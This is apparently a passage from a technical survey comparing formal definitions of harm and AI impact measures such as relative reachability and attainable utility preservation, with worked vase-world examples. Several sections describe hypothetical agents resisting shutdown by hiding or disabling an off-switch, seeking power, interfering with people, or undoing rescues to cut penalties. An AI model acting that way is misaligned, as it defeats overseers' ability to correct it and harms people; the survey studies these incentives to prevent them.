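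### Thefts that prevent worse thefts

Richens and colleagues handle the two thieves with path-specific harm. As before, we replay the case under the default action, but now the change of action affects the outcome only along causal paths the modeller selects. On the other paths, each variable responds as if the agent's action had not changed. For the robbery, Richens and colleagues block the path from Alice's action to Eve's, so in the replay Alice leaves Bob alone and Eve stays away, as she actually did. If Bob's utility is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them, Alice's direct harm is 1. The rival formula, with a default utility of 1, also gives 1.

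Blocking a path and holding a variable fixed have much the same effect here, but the two groups disagree about who should decide what to fix. Under the definition of actual cause, any set of facts can be held fixed, so we have to search all such sets, whereas under path-specific harm the modeller picks the paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result, and ask for a principled way of choosing the paths. Richens and colleagues answer that researchers who measure causal effects along particular paths also choose those paths to fit their question, and that choosing a default utility is similar.

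Two cases of "preventing worse" show the reason for allowing a choice of default. In the first, Bob has $2 and Eve is about to steal both. Alice steals $1 before Eve can act, which makes Eve's theft impossible. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and will torture him to death. Alice is too far away to save him, so she shoots him, and he dies painlessly. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him. Yet the two cases have the same causal equations, because in both Alice brings about the middle outcome of three and prevents the worst.

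For the theft, Richens and colleagues block the path from Alice's theft to Eve's. Bob then keeps $2 in the replay, so Alice harmed him by $1. For the shooting, they leave the path from the shot to the torture open, because the purpose of the shot was to spare Bob the torture. The harm is therefore 0.

In the rival account, if the default is the best of the three outcomes, Alice harms Bob in both cases, but not strictly. A modeller could separate the cases by lowering the default for the shooting to the utility of a painless death, so that H1 fails. Beckers and colleagues make a similar adjustment for a woman whose rescuer breaks her arm while pulling her from a river. If getting out alive is all that matters to her, the rescue does not harm her. In both accounts, someone adjusts an input after seeing the case until the result seems right. That may help people state a moral disagreement clearly,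 but an agent needs the paths or the default to be specified before it acts.

### The two treatments again

For the two treatments with an 80% survival rate, Beckers and colleagues calculate harms of 16% and 20%, while Richens and colleagues calculate 0% and 10%. Both teams assume that the patient factors behind these outcomes are independent. The table groups the 20 deaths after each treatment by what would have happened otherwise.

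| Deaths per 100 patients treated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Would have survived only with the other treatment | 16 | 6 |
| Would have died in any case | 4 | 4 |

Richens and colleagues count only the first row, because their default is no treatment. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative and set the default utility to that of a cured patient. Of the 20 patients who die after treatment 1, treatment 2 would have saved the 80% who are not allergic to it, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all patients. The remaining four die of the disease whatever the doctor does. In Beckers and colleagues' view, treatment 1 did not harm these four, because it did not interfere with the disease and so there is no fact we can hold fixed that would save them.

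Under treatment 2, too, four of the patients who died would have died without treatment, but here the treatment killed them before the disease could. As with the two thieves, we hold fixed that the disease did not kill them. With that fixed, they would have lived without the treatment, so treatment 2 caused all 20 deaths.

The two accounts rank the treatments in the same order for different reasons. A but-for test against every alternative would give 16% for both treatments, so the whole difference between the treatments in the rival account comes from the four patients whom no choice could have saved. It seems odd to prefer treatment 1 because of those four patients. A more natural reason is that treatment 2 kills ten patients who would have recovered on their own.

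Beckers and colleagues object to the approach that gives 0 and 10% because it uses but-for causation, compares each treatment with only one alternative, and takes no treatment as the default. The last objection matters most in practice, because with that default a sufficiently harm-averse doctor treats nobody rather than use treatment 2. Under the rival account, neglect is harmful because 46 of the 50 patients in every hundred who die untreated would have survived at least one of the treatments. Even if treatment 2 were the only one available, leaving patients untreated would harm 40% of them, compared with 20% if they were treated.

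Richens and colleagues reply that medical researchers usually measure a drug's harm against a placebo, not against the best option for each patient. If treatment 1 fails a patient whom treatment 2 would have cured, researchers call treatment 1 less effective for her, not harmful. This is a fair description of drug trials, but a doctor choosing between the treatments also needs to know what each patient would lose by not getting the other one.

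The expanded 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* connects this disagreement to a debate about precision medicine. Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating whenever treatment raises the average recovery rate. Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to the patients whom a treatment kills, and seem to favour treating only if the probability of benefit exceeds 1 + λ times the probability of harm. Beckers and colleagues point out that this rule amounts to maximising the harm-penalised utility of Richens and his co-authors when there are two outcomes and the default is no treatment, and raise the same objections to it.

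### Blaming the wrong person

Richens and colleagues accept that a harmful action must cause a bad outcome, but they argue that not every action that causes one is harmful. In their main example, a soldier is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

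Nothing the officer could have done would have saved the soldier. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, so we may hold that fact fixed. With it fixed, if the officer attempts a rescue, the second sharpshooter does not fire and the soldier lives. The officer's inaction is therefore an actual cause of the death. The default utility has to be higher than the utility of being dead, because otherwise the second sharpshooter did no harm either. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier. H3 does not block this conclusion, because a rescue attempt would have ended equally badly, not worse.

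The example is hard to dismiss because it has the same structure as the two thieves example. In both, a third party would have stepped in if the agent had acted differently, and we hold that person's inaction fixed. If this reasoning shows that Alice harmed Bob, it also shows that the officer harmed the soldier. Perhaps the cases feel different because Alice took something, whereas the officer only failed to help, but neither the equations nor the default utility represents that distinction. Path-specific harm gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but only because the modeller blocks the path through Eve and leaves the path through the first sharpshooter open.

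The 16% figure may have the same problem. The four patients who die after treatment 1 and are allergic to treatment 2 have no allergic reaction, because they never take treatment 2. If treatment 2 would have cured their disease had the reaction not killed them first, then they live when we switch them to treatment 2 and hold the absence of a reaction fixed. Treatment 1 then harms 20% of patients, the same as treatment 2. The difference between the treatments therefore depends on whether treatment 2 would have cured these patients without the reaction, which Beckers and colleagues leave open because they do not write out the causal model behind their figures.

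Another objection does not depend on holding any facts fixed. Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs, and she keeps them. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as harming Bob, since giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. This happens because the same default utility applies to everyone who affects Bob. Default actions can differ from person to person, so Alice's can be to keep her clubs and Eve's to leave Bob alone.

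Comparing outcomes with a default utility can also miss a harm. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals $K from him by hacking his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $K. If the default is the $1 Bob started and ended with, H1 fails and Alice does not count as harming him. To get a harm of K, the modeller must set the default to at least 1 + K, so what Bob is entitled to expect would depend on how much Alice stole. Ordinary counterfactual harm is also 0 here, and Richens and colleagues need the path-specific version to get K.

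The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* does not discuss the soldier or the second golf-club case.

### The cost of calculating it

Searching over the facts to hold fixed takes a lot of computation. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an event caused harm is DP-complete. Problems in the class DP combine a search for an example with a check that no example of another kind exists. Here we search for an alternative and a set of facts that satisfy AC2, and check that no smaller cause suffices. Computing the amount of harm is complete for a related class, FP^NP[log n], because a binary search over the possible amounts requires only a logarithmic number of hard yes-or-no questions. Both problems probably take time exponential in the number of variables. Ten intermediate variables give 1,024 sets of facts to try, and thirty give over a billion.

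Beckers and colleagues do not expect this to be a major obstacle. They think that many useful models will have few variables and that symmetries will simplify larger ones. They also say the but-for test is often sufficient, in which case the time required grows only with the number of alternative actions. Richens and colleagues are less optimistic, because people tend to use machine learning where nobody can list all the actions and outcomes. Even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of both. A designer could try a limited number of doses but would still have to search over facts.

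*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* presents a formula for the causal account that avoids this search. Given that a baseline decision led to a harmless outcome, the formula calculates the probability that another decision would have led to a harmful one. It holds no intermediate facts fixed, which makes it easier to apply to an agent's internal model. But it does not apply when the baseline would also have led to a harmful outcome, so it cannot detect the harm done by a thief who robs her victim just before another thief would have.

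## Relative reachability, attainable utility and future tasks

Impact measures are designed to work without the utilities that both definitions of harm require. Most compare what the agent could still do after an action with what it could have done otherwise. Breaking a vase therefore counts as a loss, whether or not anyone valued it, because the agent can no longer do tasks that require it.

### Why it is not enough to penalise irreversible steps

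Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest value of E[γᴺ] that any policy achieves,

where N is the number of steps from x to y and E stands for the expected value. With γ = 0.9, the state the agent is already in has a reachability of 1, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state it can never get to has 0. If γ is 1, distance stops mattering, and R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get there.

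The simplest penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the actual state and s′ the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability. Earlier researchers used a similar test for safe exploration, which means preventing damage while an agent is still learning. They required the agent to remain able to return to its starting state.

Unreachability rises to its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does one thing it cannot undo. A robot that breaks a hundred vases therefore gets the same penalty as one that breaks a single vase. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has already broken an egg for an omelette and so receives no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

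The problem also appears in a small test world where a box blocks the robot's way. The robot can push the box down into a corner, where it will stay for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. After pushing it to the right, the robot can push it back, but the robot then stands on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting state. Both paths incur a penalty of 1, so the robot takes the shorter one and wedges the box in the corner. Changing the penalty weight λ does not help, because λ multiplies the same 1 on both paths.

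### Relative reachability

To make the penalty grow with the damage, Krakovna and colleagues compare the reachability of every state, and not only that of the baseline. Relative reachability is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x)),

where the sum runs over all states x and |S| is the number of states. For each state, we ask how much harder it is to reach from where the agent is than from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero, and we average the results.

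Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a world with two vases, where the only possible change is that a vase breaks. The world has four states: both vases intact, only the first intact, only the second intact, and neither intact. When γ is 1, an agent that breaks the first vase makes the two states with that vase intact unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4. Breaking both vases leaves only one state reachable, so the penalty is 3/4.

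Suppose instead that the agent has broken the first vase, while in the baseline only the second is broken. The agent can reach two states in either case, but it can no longer reach one of the states it could have reached from the baseline, so the penalty is 1/4. An alternative measure called empowerment would not capture this difference, because it measures the agent's control over its future roughly by how many states the agent can reliably reach, and that number is the same in both cases.

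The penalty grows with the damage but levels off quickly. In a world with many vases and no other differences between states, each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. A robot that has broken ten vases therefore has almost no reason to spare the rest, which is the problem the measure was supposed to solve. This happens because the measure gives equal weight to every combination of intact and broken vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could learn better weights from human feedback, but the measure would then depend on some of the information about people's values that impact measures were meant to do without.

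In a large environment, the agent may never return to exactly the same state, so Krakovna and colleagues describe a version that gives partial credit for reaching similar states. The credit is e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the state the agent reaches and the target state. A robot that puts a chair back a centimetre from its old position could then get nearly full credit, if the designer has chosen a sensible distance measure.

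### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the list of states with a list of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂, … that the agent might have to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing Rᵢ as well as possible, and let ∅ be the no-op. The AUP penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

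The scale makes the penalty less sensitive to the units of the auxiliary rewards. The designer can set it to the penalty for some mild action or, if those rewards are all positive, to Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total value the agent could attain after doing nothing for one step. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such measures, describes the penalty as a normalised distance between two lists of attainable values, one for acting and one for not acting.

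The auxiliary rewards need not include the correct one. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. For example, spilt paint on a factory floor hinders every objective that requires a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many rewards will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have written.

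Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be wrong. With the first choice of scale, λ also has a natural limit of 1 in tasks that end when the agent reaches its goal. The agent can earn no auxiliary reward after the task ends, so the penalty for finishing equals the scale. Dividing the penalty by the scale and multiplying by λ gives a deduction of λ. If finishing earns 1, the agent nets 1 − λ, so it never finishes when λ exceeds 1.

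### A vase world with four states

We can calculate both measures by hand in a world where a robot has to cross a room from left to right with a vase in the way. The robot is on the left or the right and the vase is intact or broken, which makes four states. In each step, the robot can do nothing, go around the vase to the other side, or go through it to the other side, which breaks the vase if it is intact. Arriving on the right earns a reward of 1, going around the vase subtracts 0.1 for effort, and γ is 0.9.

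The baseline is the state after doing nothing, with the robot on the left and the vase intact. The table shows how reachable each state is after each action.

| State to reach | After doing nothing | After going around | After going through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right, intact | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Left, broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right, broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

After going around, the robot has lost 0.1 in the first row and 0.09 in the last, so relative reachability is (0.1 + 0.09)/4 = 0.0475. After going through, it has lost 1 in the first row and 0.9 in the second, so relative reachability is (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475, ten times as much.

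For AUP, suppose there are three auxiliary rewards. The first is 1 for every step in which the vase is intact, the second is 1 when the robot is on the left, and the third is 1 when the robot is on the right. The next table gives the value of each action for each reward.

| Auxiliary reward | Do nothing | Go around | Go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Robot on the left | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
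| Robot on the right | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |

A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Going through still earns 1 for an intact vase because the vase is whole during the current step. The scale is the sum of the first column of values, 28.1. Going around changes two values by 0.9 each, so its penalty is 1.8/28.1, or about 0.064. Going through also loses 9 on the intact vase, so its penalty is 10.8/28.1, or about 0.384.

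If the robot stays put once it has arrived and incurs no further penalty, it goes around the vase for any λ between about 0.23 and 19 with relative reachability, and between about 0.31 and 14 with AUP. With either penalty, it breaks the vase when λ is below the range and does nothing when λ is above it.

The AUP result depends on the auxiliary rewards. Without the reward for an intact vase, both routes have a penalty of 1.8/18.1, so the robot takes the one with the higher task reward and breaks the vase. The designer doesn't have to think of vases if the auxiliary rewards are random. Turner and colleagues draw them by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. In our world, an intact-vase state gets the highest number half the time, and the robot can then no longer reach the best state after breaking the vase. If γ is close to 1, the robot can attain on average 4/5 per step with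 all four states available but only 2/3 with two. With many random rewards, the penalty for breaking the vase is therefore about a sixth of the scale, and the penalty for going around is close to zero.

Random rewards of this kind become much less useful as the world grows. With ten vases, the first breakage reduces the number of reachable states from 2,048 to 1,024, but the highest of 1,024 random numbers is nearly as high as the highest of 2,048, so the penalty is less than a thousandth of the scale. Turner and colleagues expect a few auxiliary rewards related to the task to work better in complicated settings. They imagine training an agent first to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets, and using what it learned from these tasks to compute the penalty for a more ambitious one. With a separate reward for each intact vase, the penalty for the hundredth breakage would be as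 large as for the first.

The normalised penalty also depends on the choice of scale. Adding 1 to every auxiliary reward does not change which behaviour is best for any of them. The penalty for going through stays at 10.8, but the scale rises from 28.1 to 58.1, so the normalised penalty falls from 0.384 to 0.186. Turner and colleagues prove that this problem disappears when the scale is itself a penalty. If we divide by the penalty for going around, then going around scores 1 and going through scores 6 under both versions of the rewards.

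### Counting losses only, or every change

Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and AUP are both cases of one formula:

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)).

Here x is a source of value, Vₓ is how much of it the agent can attain from a state, wₓ is a weight, and f determines how differences count. Unreachability also fits the formula, with the baseline state as its only source of value.

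| Measure | Sources of value | What Vₓ is | Weight | f(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | The baseline state | Reachability | 1 | max(0, v) |
| Relative reachability | Every state | Reachability | 1 / number of states | max(0, v) |
| AUP | Auxiliary rewards | Best attainable reward | 1 / scale | absolute value of v |

Turner and colleagues compare the values of two actions, whereas this formula compares the values of the resulting states. In a deterministic world, with auxiliary rewards that depend only on the state, the two comparisons differ by a factor of γ. That is why the penalty for losing the vase is 9 in the AUP table, although an intact vase has a value of 10. If AUP has one auxiliary reward per state, which is 1 the first time the agent reaches that state and 0 afterwards, the attainable rewards are the reachabilities. The two penalties then differ only in f, and a designer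 can combine either choice of f with either measure.

Counting only losses seems natural, since people rarely object when a robot becomes better able to do what they want. Counterfactual harm also counts only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* does the same, on the ground that the penalty should apply only to actions with negative effects.

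Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because they want the agent to accept correction. Suppose the designers are about to shut the agent down, so that if it does nothing, its attainable value for every auxiliary reward will be zero. If it hides in the factory, all of these values are higher than if it had done nothing. A measure that counts only losses gives hiding no penalty, while the absolute version gives it a penalty equal to the agent's entire attainable value. Accepting the shutdown incurs no penalty, because it is what happens if the agent does nothing. Shutting itself down unprompted incurs a penalty, so the agent has no reason to do that either.

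The argument also applies beyond shutdown. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that in a range of environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay in operation and keep options open. An agent that gains power therefore tends to raise many of its auxiliary values at once, and only the absolute version of the penalty counts those increases. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an AUP penalty in the objective of an assistant that people can switch off, and proves that the assistant's best first action always has the smallest possible impact.

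The basic AUP formula can still miss an attempt to avoid shutdown. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent remains on. Disabling the switch at the first step hardly changes what the agent can attain, because it could have waited and disabled the switch at the second. Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1, although with the rewards as they describe them it should be 0. Comparing with shutdown itself would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their usual γ of 0.996. Their remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates several more steps of doing nothing after disabling the switch and after waiting, until one branch ends in shutdown, and compares the attainable values at that point.

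Krakovna and colleagues object that the absolute version can hinder desirable changes more than a penalty on losses does. Suppose that in the vase world a shelf is about to fall on the vase, and the robot moves the vase out of danger as it crosses the room. In the baseline state, the robot is on the left and the vase is broken, whereas in the actual state the robot is on the right and the vase is intact. Relative reachability gives this rescue a penalty of 0.0475, the same as for walking around the vase. With absolute values, the penalty is 0.5225, the same as for breaking a vase that was in no danger.

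The absolute version thus uses one penalty to limit both damage and power, although the two may need different weights. A designer could count gains at a tenth of the rate for losses, which would greatly reduce the penalty for rescues but also cut the penalty for resisting shutdown to a tenth. The better version depends on whether the agent is more likely to resist its designers or to be in a position to prevent damage. For a cleaning robot, the case for counting only losses looks strong. The shutdown argument matters more as agents become able to resist shutdown.

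### Future tasks

The formulas above work backwards from intuitions about what a side effect is. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a measure from the reason side effects matter, which they take to be that we may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. When the current task ends, the agent may receive a second, unknown task, starting from whatever state it has left behind. Each possible task i is to reach one goal state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. The agent receives a bonus of

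β Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability of task i, Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of its goal, and β sets the importance of future tasks. The agent receives the full bonus in the final state and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each earlier step, since γ can stand for the probability that the current task continues. More complicated tasks should mostly take care of themselves. An agent that could still use either of two vases can usually do a task that needs both.

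With β = 1, the full bonus in our vase world is 0.9025 if the robot does nothing or goes around, and 0.475 if it goes through. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the agent would optimize only for reversibility. The full method includes many more tasks, so it also distinguishes a broken egg from a burnt kitchen.

A plain bonus, however, rewards the agent for preserving options that would have disappeared without it. If a person is eating a meal, any future task that involves the food is about to become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues calculate when such interference arises in a world with two states. By default, the first state permanently changes into the second, but the agent can prevent this. The agent gains from preventing the change whenever F(first) > (1 − γ)F(second). At γ = 0.99, the first state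 need only be slightly more than a hundredth as likely as the second to be the next goal.

To remove this incentive, they add an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Both agents then pursue the same future task, and the bonus arrives only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the value of the task in a deterministic world is

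γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′).

Once the person in the baseline has eaten the food, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the food away. Compared with following the baseline, the real agent loses γⁿ′ − min(γⁿ, γⁿ′) = max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ) on each task. The average of this loss over equally likely tasks is relative reachability. In the vase world, the bonus becomes 0.9025 for doing nothing, 0.855 for going around and 0.4275 for going through. The shortfalls relative to doing nothing are 0.0475 and 0.475, as before.

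The 2020 paper therefore gives a better derivation of an old formula. It also proves that, in a deterministic world and without a task reward, no policy receives a larger total bonus than the baseline policy. This baseline runs from the start of the episode, whereas AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step.

The proof does not cover environments with randomness. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Suppose the future task is to use the vase and there is no discounting. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in 90% of its own runs and, independently, in 90% of the reference agent's runs, so both can complete the task with probability 0.81. If the agent blocks the person, its own vase always survives and the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent gains by interfering.

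Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing this by giving both agents the same random events. The person then knocks over both vases or neither, and the probability is 0.9 whether or not the agent blocks her. Counterfactual harm requires the same replay, and they say it is unclear how to carry it out outside a simulator. AUP avoids the replay by comparing average values, but the vases an action saves can then cancel out the vases it breaks.

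All of these measures concern the agent's own options. A robot that takes someone's only key might still be able to do everything it could do before. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both AUP and future tasks focus on the agent's options, and proposes protecting the people affected instead.

### Low impact on the world itself

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, measure changes in the world directly. They consider a very powerful AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and give it an objective of the usual form, U = u − μR, where u represents the goal, R is the impact and μ is the penalty weight. They cap u so that no amount of success can outweigh an unlimited impact. For the baseline, they imagine that the AI is switched on by a signal sent through a wire, with a tiny chance that the signal fails to arrive.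 R compares the AI's predictions for the world if the signal arrives with its predictions if it does not.

No two such worlds would match atom for atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these facts. Because R compares predictions, an effect that nobody could foresee does not count. For example, if the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings a close election, its impact is still low.

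One of their formulas defines R as the largest difference, over all combinations of these facts, between the probability with the AI on and the probability with it off. Using many facts is meant to make this formula safe, but it can also make R tiny when the AI has a large effect. Suppose the facts are 100 independent coin tosses and the AI fixes 50 of them. Each combination had a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰ and now has either 1/2⁵⁰ or 0, so R is only about 10⁻¹⁵. Half the sum of the absolute differences would be almost 1. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the measure, and this example suggests they would need one.

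Another of their proposals takes a large set of utility functions and measures how much the expected value of any of them depends on whether the AI is on. This resembles AUP, since it takes absolute differences over many possible goals. But AUP uses the value the agent could attain by pursuing each goal, while Armstrong and Levinstein use the world's expected value according to that goal. If the AI took someone's only key, Armstrong and Levinstein's measure could include the loss through the owner's utility.

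A low-impact AI may be too cautious to be useful, so "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" also looks for ways to permit a chosen effect. In one example, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own answer to have little impact. Since both are actually on, the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

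The simplest way to get useful work is to start with a very large penalty weight μ and reduce it until the AI does something. Turner recommends this procedure for AUP because it lowers the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Either the safe or the dangerous outcome can happen in our vase world with the AUP penalty. If going around the vase uses up 0.1 of the reward, the robot starts to go around it when the weight falls to about 14. If going around uses up 0.9, the robot does nothing until the weight falls to about 2.6, and then it breaks the vase.

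## The reference point: initial state, inaction, default action or default utility

In the four-state vase world, only the robot moves, so doing nothing leaves the starting state unchanged. When people, conveyor belts or cars also move, the starting state differs from the result of inaction, and the action that scores best under an impact measure can reverse depending on which of the two the designer uses as the reference point. Researchers who define harm face the same choice when they pick a default action or a default utility.

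### The starting state

A starting-state baseline penalises changes the agent did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands (an example from Turner and colleagues), so it gives the agent a reason to interfere with them.

Krakovna and colleagues test for interference in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, modeled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right each time the agent acts, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. The agent needs the same number of steps to reach the goal whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt on the way.

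They train the agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. For each combination they try eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and keep the best one. They score the desired behaviour 1 and the undesired behaviour 0, and hide this score from the agent.

With the starting state as baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP score 0 because they take the sushi off the belt and the person goes hungry. Once someone has eaten the sushi, the agent can never again reach a state that contains it, and removing the dish prevents this loss. An agent with no penalty scores 0.8, so the penalty makes the behaviour worse here. With either inaction baseline, the score is close to 1.

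Plain unreachability avoids interference too, but only because the agent cannot restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1.

The agent loses no reward by interfering in this world, so even a tiny penalty can make it interfere. The experiment shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure its strength. If taking the sushi required a detour, an agent with a low enough penalty weight would leave it alone.

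A starting-state baseline can also give an agent an incentive to undo its own work. Turner and colleagues warn of a factory robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart. If the robot earns its reward when it finishes the car, dismantling the car afterwards lowers the penalty by bringing the factory closer to its starting state.

### Inaction from the start

In the sushi restaurant, the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode, so with this baseline the agent gains nothing by taking it away.

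Using inaction as the reference point can cause a problem called offsetting when the task is to prevent something. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing items that someone has thrown away by mistake. If the robot had done nothing, a discarded vase would be gone, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase exists. The robot may therefore rescue the vase, collect the reward and then dispose of the vase after all.

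Krakovna and colleagues built a second gridworld to test for it. A vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking it off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps, which leaves plenty of time to put it back. These are the results for relative reachability with discounting:

| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Rescues the vase and leaves it safe |
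| Inaction from the start | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase and leaves it safe |

The starting-state baseline does well in the vase world because the vase was intact at the start. Both worlds are needed to reveal the weaknesses of both baselines.

Offsetting also depends on the deviation measure. After rescuing the vase, the agent can still reach any state in which the vase is broken by putting it back on the belt and waiting. Without discounting, the rescue therefore causes no loss, and a measure that counts only losses gives the agent no reason to undo it. With discounting, the delay in reaching those states counts as a small loss. The agent has already collected its reward of 50, so it breaks the vase to avoid the penalty. Every version that counts gains as well as losses leads to offsetting,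 with or without discounting.

Using inaction from the start as the reference point also gives odd results when people respond to the agent. If a family buys new furniture to make room for its robot, the purchase counts as the robot's impact, because the family would not have bought it for a robot that never moved.

### Inaction at each step

Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back in danger counts as damage. The agent incurs the penalty for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward, and cannot cancel that penalty later.

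They explain the three baselines as three assumptions about how the world comes to suit people's purposes. The starting state is a suitable baseline if people had already arranged things well when the agent arrived. Inaction from the start is suitable if the processes then under way would have led to a good result. Stepwise inaction is suitable if people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as the family did when it bought furniture.

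But a baseline that restarts at every step misses delayed damage. Suppose the robot puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still intact a moment later, so the robot incurs no penalty. When the vase reaches the end, it would break even if the robot did nothing at that step, so the breakage is part of the baseline and the robot again incurs no penalty. The robot could also get a person to break the vase without being penalized, provided that she waits until a later step.

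Inaction rollouts, the remedy for the disabled off-switch, are meant to fix this too. The vase breaks in the run that follows the action and survives in the run that follows a no-op. Krakovna and colleagues give every step of a run some weight by defining its rollout value as

(1 − γ)(V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …),

where Vₖ is the value attainable k steps into the run. They then apply the deviation measure to the difference between the two rollout values.

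Let V be 1 while the agent can still have an intact vase and 0 afterwards, and let γ be 0.9. If the vase breaks two steps into the run, the rollout value after putting it on the belt is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. Without that action the value is 1, so the penalty is 0.81. Damage k steps later is weighted by γᵏ. If the vase broke after 50 steps, the penalty would be about 0.005, so the rollout penalty includes very late damage but gives it almost no weight.

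Turner and colleagues instead compare the two runs at one future step, the ninth step of the episode in their gridworlds. This comparison is easier to compute and gives full weight to damage that has happened by then, but it leaves out any later damage.

### Running a red light

Rollouts penalise the agent when it sets delayed damage in motion, but they don't give it a reason to stop the damage afterwards. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, argues that this weakness comes from the very feature that prevents offsetting. (Vika is the name under which Victoria Krakovna posts on the forum LessWrong.)

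In her main example, an agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B and earns a reward on arrival. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps a constant speed by default. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. A good driver would brake, wait and accelerate again.

Ignoring discounting, suppose that running over the pedestrian counts as a loss of 100. When the agent first accelerates, the inaction rollout ends with the pedestrian dead, so the agent incurs a penalty of 100λ. When it reaches the light, doing nothing means driving on, so driving on adds no penalty. Braking would delay the reward without removing the earlier penalty. If the reward was large enough for the agent to set off, it now runs over the pedestrian. If the measure also counts gains, braking incurs another penalty of 100λ, because saving the pedestrian is a change from the default.

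If the reference point is inaction from the start, the car would still be parked at A and the pedestrian would be alive. Driving on then carries a penalty of 100λ and braking carries none, so the agent brakes if λ is large enough.

In a milder example with the same structure, an agent that has to go to a shop opens the front door to leave the house. Under the stepwise baseline, the open door is now the default, so the agent has no reason to close it, even though strangers might walk in.

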